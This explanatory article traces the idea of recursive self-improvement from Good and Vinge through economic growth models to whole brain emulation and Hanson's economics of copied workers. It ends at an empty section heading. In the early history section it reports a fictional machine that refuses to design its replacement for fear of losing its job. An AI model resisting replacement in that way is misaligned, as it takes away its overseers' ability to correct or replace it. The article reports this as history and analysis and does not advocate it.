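# Recursive self-improvement: the feedback loop from copying and improving human intelligence

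## The argument in outline

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building AI themselves. Humans may still do part of the work. Some writers expect it to cause an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid, accelerating growth of machine intelligence that leaves human ability far behind. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea for decades before any machine could contribute much to its own design. Economists and AI companies now discuss it too, because AI systems write code and run experiments for the people who build the next generation of AI.

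Books, schools and computers have made people more productive thinkers, but none could produce another thinker. A new researcher still takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Software that could do a researcher's work would change this, because another copy of a program costs little beyond the computer that runs it. The argument for a runaway process starts from that difference.

1. Human intelligence drives technology. If the number and ability of the minds at work set the pace of invention, then more minds, or better ones, should quicken it. Economic history is the main test: growth sped up for a long time and then stopped speeding up, and both facts need explaining.

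2. Technology becomes able to copy human intelligence. One possible route is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Another is to train software on the products of human work until it can do the work. The first route depends on how much detail a scan must capture, the second on whether the products contain enough of the skill that made them.

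3. People multiply the copies and improve them. Multiplying takes computers and electricity. Improving them assumes that human ability is not already near a ceiling.

4. The improved copies take over the copying and improving, so that the output of the process becomes its input. This depends on whether a program can alter programs like itself without spoiling them, and on whether research also needs things that AI cannot supply, such as chips, fresh data or human judgement.

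5. Progress therefore feeds on itself. How strongly it does so depends on whether each gain in ability outruns the growing difficulty of the next one, on how long one trip around the loop takes, and on whether the loop spreads from software to chip-making and the rest of the economy.

One can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. A loop exists as soon as AI does some of the work of building AI. Whether the loop accelerates progress is a quantitative question, which was mostly left out of the early statements of the argument.

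### Where the argument came from

In a 1951 text quoted by Muehlhauser (2012), Alan Turing thought that machines, once they began to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". No one had yet proposed how this would happen. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Turing, added the idea that the machines would do the designing. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he imagined putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, at which point an explosion "will clearly occur".

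Three years later, Good (1962) gave a fuller sketch in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine as intelligent as a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would probably cost many times more, and spending a small percentage on top of that would produce "the baby Newton and better". People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

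The third version is the most widely quoted. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

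Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical. But if people could build one, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. Such a machine could instead improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Both variants, building a successor and upgrading oneself, have stayed in the literature.

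Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added a claim about speed to the argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that greater-than-human intelligence would drive faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected another jump of that size and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also acknowledged that hardware progress could level off because nobody managed to automate the increasingly complex design work behind it, which would prevent the feedback loop from forming.

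The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised it and may well have coined it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses the phrase in its glossary definition of a "seed AI", a system built to understand and improve itself. "Recursive" means that the system also gets better at making improvements. Yudkowsky thought the most likely result was an extremely fast rise to superintelligence, helped by extra hardware and by the speed of transistors compared with neurons.

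### What "unquestionably" leaves out

On Good's premise, people designed the first ultraintelligent machine and the machine is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself. If the same reasoning applies to each new machine, an endless series of better machines follows, but it does not follow that there will be an intelligence explosion.

Suppose that the first machine is 50% more able than its makers, the second improves on the first by 25%, and each later gain is half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, yet ability never reaches 2.4 times the makers' level. Or suppose that every gain is 50%, but each design job takes twice as long as the one before. Ability then grows without limit, but more and more slowly. Gains of 50% at equal intervals give growth at a steady percentage rate. An explosion requires growing gains or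 shrinking intervals, and the premise doesn't guarantee either.

J. Storrs Hall found a similar gap in a related argument. If humans can eventually build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI could build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either the AI or humans can improve themselves without limit.

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing step as an explicit premise, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Economists have since described the usual ways this step can fail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Good's sentence as an example of treating full automation as sufficient for acceleration. In the paper's models, the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find as research goes on, or if the loop has to wait for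 an input that AI does not provide.

Good was more careful elsewhere than his famous sentence suggests. In a 1962 essay, he admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. In a note to the same essay, he explained that "explosive" meant far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. A single large jump would meet that description, even without endless acceleration. His guess about doubling the cost also covers only the step from human level to the first ultraintelligent machine, not the step from that machine to the next.

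### One term, several meanings

By 2026 "recursive self-improvement" had come to cover very different situations. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, catalogued sixty years of usage in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He found that writers in this field coin most terms once and never reuse them, while a few shared phrases each have several meanings. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic used "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and added that no one had reached that point. The same month, Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound.

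AI companies disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some include any contribution by AI to improving models, while others include only AI that works towards that goal by itself. The process is not new under the broader definition. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Fortune that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the narrower definition, under which an AI designs its next version, which then designs the version after that.

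Cunningham also records milestones that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra has placed between these readings. Cotra defines them by what would happen to a field of work without its humans or without its AIs. At "adequacy", the AIs could just barely keep producing on their own. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing all the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left. A laboratory could pass adequacy and still get nearly all its speed from its human staff.

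Cunningham and colleagues largely avoid the disputed phrase and define separate conditions. They call research automatable when AI alone can improve technology at least as much as human researchers can at the same cost. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much narrower meaning than Good's.

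None of these conditions guarantees the next. Research may be automatable while companies go on employing people, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. A laboratory that replaced every researcher with an equally good AI at the same price would advance exactly as fast as before. Research can also accelerate without replacing anyone, if steadily improving AI raises the pace while the human staff stays fixed. A speed-up that the company buys by adding chips every year does not count as acceleration here. An acceleration that sustains itself for a while can still end, long before anything approaches infinity, if the feedback weakens as some input runs short.

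### The "self" in self-improvement

Critics also question the word "self." Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is and where the boundary of the system lies. The question is fair, because the word leaves out the company and people involved in producing a new model. The company chooses the model's goals, buys the chips, gathers the data and pays people to judge the results.

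Salvaggio's sharper point is that any process of improvement requires judgement. Something has to produce a signal that separates better from worse, and revise it when it misleads. Automatic tests can often provide that signal for code, but there is no such test for whether a research question deserves a year of work. Salvaggio compares a closed loop without fresh direction to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where the sound gets louder but carries less and less information.

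One answer is that the self that improves is a whole research organisation, including its people and computers, rather than a single program. Good noted in 1962 that if several machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or many would be a matter of definition. Vinge counted large computer networks together with their users as a possible superhuman intelligence. The analyst Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that AI that automates scientific research could be a single system or a collection of systems.

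In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, the central loop starts with algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power a given level of AI ability requires. Greater efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems contribute to research that raises efficiency further. Human researchers, data and computing power for experiments also feed into this loop, and in a wider loop, economic output pays for more computers and data. The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one very weak link weakens the whole loop.

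So a feedback loop can exist without any single system improving itself. But a loop that spans a larger unit includes more parts that AI does not make or control, and any of them can limit its speed. The objection to the word "self" still matters in practice because it raises the question of which part is slowest.

### Kinds of growth

The argument requires more precise terms than "explosion" and "exponential", which people use loosely in everyday speech. The simplest measure of growth is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double.

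Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but it is not accelerating in the sense that matters here, because its percentage growth each year never changes. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. In hyperbolic growth, it shrinks by the same proportion at every doubling. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, the third three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within twenty-four months. The following illustration starts each kind of growth with a doubling time of a year.

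| Kind of growth | Successive doubling times, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | 12, 15, 18, 21, … | about 21 years |
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12, … | 10 years |
| Faster than exponential, never infinite | 12, 6, 4, 3, … | just under 3 years |
| Hyperbolic | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | just under 2 years |

In the third row, successive doublings take twelve months divided by one, two, three, four and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose terms Cunningham lists, call this a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at any moment. In their "Type II" explosion, shown in the last row, output becomes infinite in finite time.

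Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve must eventually stop describing the world. It can still be informative about the years before that. David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to the history of world output and concluded, in a line that Cunningham quotes, "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big."

Some economists define explosive growth by how fast it is, not by whether the growth rate keeps rising. Tom Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is gross world product rising by more than 30% a year, and William Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity is 20%. Output growing at a steady 31% would pass both, doubling about every two and a half years, but its growth would still be exponential. Robin Hanson has suggested that the world economy's doubling time could drop from about fifteen years to between a week and a month. People living through that would call it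 an explosion even if the doubling time then stopped shrinking.

These curves are hard to distinguish using early measurements. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after ten years. Yet the first three doublings take about 33 months, compared with 36 for exponential growth, and a three-month difference is easy to miss in noisy data.

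## Why earlier growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

Growth has sped up before, although people who expect recursive self-improvement often say it would disrupt the world more than any earlier process. The usual explanation for the earlier speedup resembles the argument about AI. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. This loop ran for thousands of years before growth stopped accelerating.

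### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer turned the loop into a model. Ideas differ from most goods because one person's use of an invention leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and that everyone benefits from the result. Twice as many people then improve technology at twice the percentage rate. If P is the population, T the level of technology and g the research productivity of each person, then:

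growth rate of T = g × P

The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus. When income rises above a certain low level, population grows until the gain is gone. The amount of land does not change, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, the population that can live at that low income rises with the cube of T. The cube of a number grows three times as fast as the number itself, in percentage terms, which gives:

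growth rate of P = 3g × P

Population growth is then hyperbolic, with each doubling taking half as long as the last.

Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Annual growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. If that relationship held exactly, the population would take 100 years to grow from one billion to two, and another 50 to reach four. In Kremer's figures, the two steps took about 110 and 45 years. Some agreement is inevitable, because the half-point estimate is partly based on the same figures. But growth rose greatly over the long run, from below 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC to an average of 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600, and to 2% in the 1960s.

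Kremer also tested his model against a natural experiment. Around the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. A larger region would have started with more people, so under the model its technology should have advanced faster. By 1500 the regions' technology ranked in exactly the order of their land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The population of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

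That calculation leaves out other differences between the regions, such as climate and the local plants and animals, and five places are too few to separate the causes. The model also fits the data loosely. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, compared with an estimate of 0.36.

### How the loop broke

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve to 24 population estimates. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, but the formula was a serious fit to the data. Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula predicted the population would be doubling every five years by 2016. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted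 doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. In the same article, the biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. At Kremer's rate, the population should have grown from four billion to eight billion in 25 years, but it took almost 50.

Kremer's fuller model includes this break. While progress is slow, population keeps up with it, and the extra output supports more people instead of raising income per person. But progress speeds up as the population grows, and people can only multiply so fast, so income per person starts to rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, partly because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children. Population growth then falls, so in this model rising incomes end the loop, without any famine or environmental collapse.

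*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. According to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that births worldwide may have fallen below the replacement level in 2026. They expect the population to peak at nine billion in 2056, about thirty years earlier than the United Nations projected in 2024.

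Falling birth rates are only part of the explanation. The population still grew about fivefold after 1900, so in Kremer's simple model technology should now be advancing five times as fast. Yet output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, according to Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Charles Jones proposed that progress gets harder as technology advances, so the population has to grow just to keep the pace steady.

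Kremer showed that one equation with this effect can fit both periods. In one example, doubling the population multiplies research output by 2.3, while doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate by a third. If the population grows by 1% a year regardless of technology, technology's growth rate settles at 2% a year. In the Malthusian past, extra output supported extra people, so the population grew as fast as technology allowed. Under that condition, the same equation gives hyperbolic growth.

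### What copyable minds would change

Software could restore that connection, because companies can spend their revenue on computers that run more AI workers. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by computational efficiency. In the models he discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power has roughly the role that land has in Kremer's. More efficient software, like better farming, supports more workers on the same resources, and those workers can look for further improvements. Unlike land, computing power can also grow, because people can build more chips. The careers charity 80,000 Hours makes the same comparison in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, where AI workers bring back the old pattern in which more output leads to a larger "population".

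AI workers would not automatically restart the feedback loop. Companies would add them only while each extra one earned more than it cost, and governments could limit their number. If AI workers only assisted human researchers instead of replacing them, the number of people would still limit the pace of research.

### One curve or several eras

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single accelerating curve best described history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he divided two million years of world output into eras of steady exponential growth. He fitted the data both as a simple sum, in which the old and new economies grow side by side, and as a blend, in which they can also help or displace each other. The table gives the doubling time of world output in each era.

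| Era | Simple sum | Blended version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years, after a phase at 58 years | 6.3 years once the transition is complete |
| Next era, if an earlier jump in speed repeats | 18 days to 4 years | 9 to 16 days |

Hanson prefers the blended version and calls its estimate for the next era remarkably precise. But that estimate relies on only three past jumps, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population. The simple sum fits the data almost as well and gives a far wider range. The timing is even less certain. Two of the dates Hanson calculated for the start of the next era were 1976 and 1996, both already past when he published them. The method also doesn't show what would cause the jump. Hanson suggested computers that replace most human labour,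 and he has separately modelled an economy of brain emulations.

Roodman went back to a single curve but added randomness. In his model, the growth rate of world output tends to rise with output, and random shocks such as plagues or inventions affect all later output. Fitted to data from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gives 2047 as the median year in which output becomes infinite, give or take 16 years.

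He then tested the model by fitting it only to data from before a given date and simulating later output. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while all four values since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. So growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than even an accelerating trend implied, and recent growth has been slower. Both results are reasons not to treat 2047 as a forecast.

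Roodman doesn't treat it as one either, and points out that output would stay finite because innovations take time to spread. When he added natural resources to a related model, the explosion used them up and output collapsed. He concludes that growth of this kind is unstable and could end in a boom or a crash.

An example of Roodman's shows where the instability comes from. Suppose one generation doubles its labour, capital, skills and technology. Output quadruples, because the economy has twice the inputs and gets twice as much from them. If people reinvest the same share of this larger output, the next generation can triple everything, and output rises ninefold. Many textbook models avoid this result by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

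### How much the ancient data can show

All these curves depend on figures for periods when hardly anyone kept counts. The researcher Ben Garfinkel found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) concluded that there is very little evidence of steady acceleration before the modern era.

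Fairly small errors in the population estimates could change how much growth appears to have sped up. In Kremer's table, population growth about doubled, from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.073% a year between AD 1 and 1600. If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times the estimate, the rates become 0.042% and 0.047%, and most of the acceleration disappears.

Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a single curve. Foraging, farming and industrial economies grew for different reasons. Much of the growth in early farming economies probably came from clearing land and spreading crops, with invention playing a smaller part than in Kremer's model.

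Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the doubts about the data were fair but mostly made him more uncertain. A model with three separate eras has more parameters than a single noisy curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also argued that separate eras fit the data since 1500 badly, because growth kept accelerating. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would look much the same. Only one acceleration is therefore well documented, which is not enough to establish a general law.

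The disagreement has a limited effect on expectations about AI. If growth comes in separate eras, another may follow, a possibility that Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* also raises. Davidson's report argues that people who cannot explain past accelerations should give some probability to a future one. But without a reliable long-run curve, we cannot use history to predict when a new era would begin, and the case for expecting one has to rest on what AI can do.

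### Technologies that help make themselves

Machine tools and computer chips contributed to their own production before AI did, and neither feedback loop has led to runaway growth. Machinists use lathes and milling machines to make parts for new ones. Engineers design chips with software that runs on earlier chips and arranges billions of transistors, too many to place by hand.

A lathe can help make another lathe but not another machinist, so people still have to decide what the new machine is for, design it, assemble it and find out why it fails. Engineers who use chip-design software likewise still choose the overall design and check that the chip does what they intended. According to 80,000 Hours, the computing power of a chip rose about a millionfold from 1971 to 2011, while investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold. That progress required a growing supply of money from outside the loop.

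An AI system that writes code while people choose the experiments is like chip-design software. A system that also chose the experiments and judged the results would take over the work that earlier tools left to people.

### Speed, time to adapt and the need for human labour

Whether this would be more disruptive than anything before depends on what "disruptive" means. If it means the speed of growth, there are precedents for breaking the record, since on Hanson's figures farming and then industry each brought growth far faster than anything earlier. An economy that doubled in weeks would be extraordinary, but the historical evidence for such fast growth is weak.

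Disruption can also mean having too little time to adapt. Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that past upheavals all became governable. Writing spread over centuries and printing over decades, and states brought nuclear weapons under deterrence and treaties. One of his tests for whether AI breaks this pattern is whether it overwhelms labour markets, schools and law within months, instead of leaving them years to adapt. But in most of his examples societies had decades or more to adapt, so the examples are little evidence of what societies could do in months. He also counts the exchange of people, crops and diseases after 1492 as an upheaval that societies absorbed, although it killed a large part of the population of the Americas.

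AI could differ most from earlier technologies in its need for human labour. Farming and industry displaced many people from their old work, but both still needed human minds, and more output usually meant more work for people. AI that could do all of a person's work would remove that need. This would not require record growth, since AI workers only slightly cheaper than people could replace them in an economy growing at 3% a year. Growth could also speed up while people were still in demand. 80,000 Hours expects wages to rise at first for tasks that AI cannot yet do, including many manual jobs, because those tasks would be bottlenecks for everything else.

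## Copying a human brain in software

The most literal way to copy human intelligence is whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan one person's brain, build a software model of its parts and run the model on a computer. If every part behaves and connects as it did in the original, the copy should have the same skills and most of the same memories.

The engineers would need to understand only how the brain's small parts work, such as how a cell responds to the signals it receives, and not how the brain produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the job to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program.

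Emulation is a stricter goal than imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would remember the event, or report that it had no such memory, because it would reproduce the causes of the person's behaviour as well as the behaviour.

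### From brain to program

The scan destroys the brain. Technicians first preserve its structure with chemicals, then cut it into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the field's standard roadmap, calls for images that resolve details of about five nanometres within each slice.

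Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron, or nerve cell, from slice to slice. It also marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The result is a wiring map called a connectome. People find and correct the software's mistakes by hand.

Next, to model how each part behaves, modellers estimate each neuron's type, whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours, how strong each synapse is and how experience changes it. A computer updates all these parts many times a second, while a simulated body and surroundings supply sensations and respond to movements. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the body and surroundings to need only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

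The last step is to check the model against recordings of the living brain and the original's behaviour. The roadmap sets several standards for success. A modest one is ordinary brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states. A harder one is the full range of human behaviour and learning. The hardest measurable standard is activity that resembles the scanned brain's more than any other brain's. A copy of a trained worker must meet that standard, because the worker's skills are part of what makes the brain individual.

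### How much detail a copy needs

The computing resources needed to run an emulation depend on how finely it has to model the brain. The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. The table gives its estimates for six of these levels, assuming a human brain running at normal speed.

| What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Memory, in terabytes |
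|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| When each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Also concentrations of small molecules such as neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| Also concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10 million |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion |

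Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap expected one of the levels in the second to fourth rows to be enough. The computing power required differs ten-million-fold across those rows, which is 25 to 45 years of hardware progress at the rates Sandberg and Bostrom assumed.

All these estimates assume that below some level, the details stop mattering. This is true of computers: one can emulate another by reproducing what happens to its bits, without modelling the electrons, because small electrical variations do not change the logic. It is not true of turbulent fluids, where small eddies affect large ones. Nobody yet knows where the cut-off lies in the brain, and according to the roadmap, emulation would be infeasible if there were none.

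Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a small mammal's brain with fairly simple models of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which a single advanced AI chip could supply in 2025. It would also take one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip held. Spreading the model over many chips provides enough memory but requires moving huge amounts of data between them.

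### Worms, flies and mice

Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has about 300 neurons, and tracing them by hand took 15 years. Researchers have since mapped about ten more individuals. Yet by 2025 the best simulations reproduced only crawling and simple responses to their surroundings, while the real worm also learns, searches for food and sleeps.

Copying a brain is difficult partly because the wiring map does not contain everything that matters. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers stimulated individual neurons with light and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

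Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned that map into a working model. Every neuron in the model followed the same simple rule, adding up incoming signals, gradually losing charge, and firing when the total was high enough. The team adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart.

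The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, which is impressive for such a crude model. This result suggests that wiring alone determines much of what some circuits do. But most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming, two behaviours whose circuits biologists already understood well. The model also had no body, its neurons were silent until someone stimulated them, and it left out most of the chemistry that changes a fly from hungry to full.

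The mouse, with about 70 million neurons, is the next large target. By 2025 the largest detailed map of a mouse brain covered one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contained some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people had corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons. Projects then under way aimed to map ten cubic millimetres. Images of a whole mouse brain would fill about a million terabytes, and those of a human brain at least two thousand times as much.

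The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in 2025 dollars for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 100 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $10 trillion. Most of the expense comes from correcting errors in the map. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the map another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI tracing methods, which make far fewer mistakes, cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the total would be well under a billion dollars.

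With a cheap map, modellers would still have to guess much of the brain's behaviour. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has. One promising technique makes the tissue swell, so that ordinary light microscopes can show individual synapses along with labels for particular molecules. A map is also a snapshot, so it doesn't show how connections change as the animal learns.

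Recordings of living brains could fill some of the gaps, but by 2025 no one had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. In mice, the record was about 1%. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, then applying what is learned to mammals. No one yet knows whether a rule from flies and fish would work in a human brain.

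### The price of a copied worker

Robin Hanson has spent decades working out what would happen if emulation succeeded. In his 1994 essay, he imagines an emulated contract lawyer who would agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school. It can borrow money to buy its computer and repay the loan from its wages. Competition among the copies lowers the wage, and copying continues until the wage reaches the lowest that any emulated contract lawyer will accept. Copies of that one lawyer could then make up a large part of the profession.

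In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware, power and cooling once emulations of about a thousand people compete for jobs. He also expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed over a very wide range of speeds.

Suppose that running one emulation at human speed costs $10,000 a year and that human lawyers earn $100,000. The first copies can charge the same rate and have $90,000 a year left after running costs, so lenders will finance more copies. Competition then pushes the wage below about $40,000, and human lawyers have to match it.

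Now suppose the client wants the work sooner and runs a copy at ten times human speed. The hardware costs $100,000 a year but delivers ten years of work, so a year of work still costs $10,000 and takes about five weeks. Two years of training would take ten weeks and $20,000 of hardware, or $20 per worker if an employer then made a thousand copies of the graduate. Hanson thinks a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a human, which would fit a year of work into nine hours.

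The number of workers would then depend on how fast factories could build hardware. If the hardware stock doubled every year, a thousand copies would become a million in ten years. This matters for growth because, as Hanson explains in *Brain emulation economies* (2015), investors today can add machines quickly but not skilled people to use them, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. In a standard economic model with that wage share, doubling the machines alone raises output by about 26%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles output.

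Hanson expects such an economy to double every few weeks. He bases this partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and partly on his sequence of past growth eras, which is weak evidence. The estimate also depends on plentiful raw materials and light regulation. Hanson notes that early emulations would lack good bodies, that newcomers need time to learn each job from their colleagues, and that governments might ban copying. He thinks a ban would only delay the change unless countries enforced it together.

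The prediction that wages would fall is stronger than the rest of the argument. The economics website Econlib published a 2016 review calling the reasoning in *The Age of Em* not very rigorous, but it also published a post accepting that copying would bring back Malthus's pattern and hold wages near subsistence. Total wealth would rise under Hanson's assumptions. People who owned shares or land could therefore live well without working, but those who had only their wages would need help from someone else.

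### Whether copies would work as one

Copies of one person might also cooperate in ways that separate people cannot. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of copies whose members would accept deletion to further the group's aims. Such a group could save a member's state when it was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks that having every task done by a worker in peak condition might multiply output several times.

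The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep the copies that learned best. All copies of a saved state start with the same loyalties, so testing some would show how far to trust the rest. Regular resets would keep their values from drifting apart. Emulations that feared deletion could not work this way, so Shulman expects the groups to outbid them for hardware in a competitive market.

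Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that perfectly shared values do not guarantee good coordination, and that contracts could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. For example, a copy could agree before its creation on how long it would run. He added that copies adapt to different jobs, and that it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into a single mind. He accepted that copies would cooperate somewhat better than strangers, but saw no reason to expect them to form groups that span a civilisation.

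Shulman and Hanson agree on much of how copies would be used day to day. In *The Age of Em*, too, short-lived copies do most of the work, at a half or a third of the usual cost. Shulman and Hanson disagree about how large the groups of copies would become, and analogies with insect colonies and human firms cannot settle that. Hanson's point about learning seems especially important for research, where each result builds on earlier ones. Shulman suggests saving a new version whenever a copy has learned something useful, but this doesn't combine the discoveries of copies that have worked separately.

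### Why other AI will probably come first

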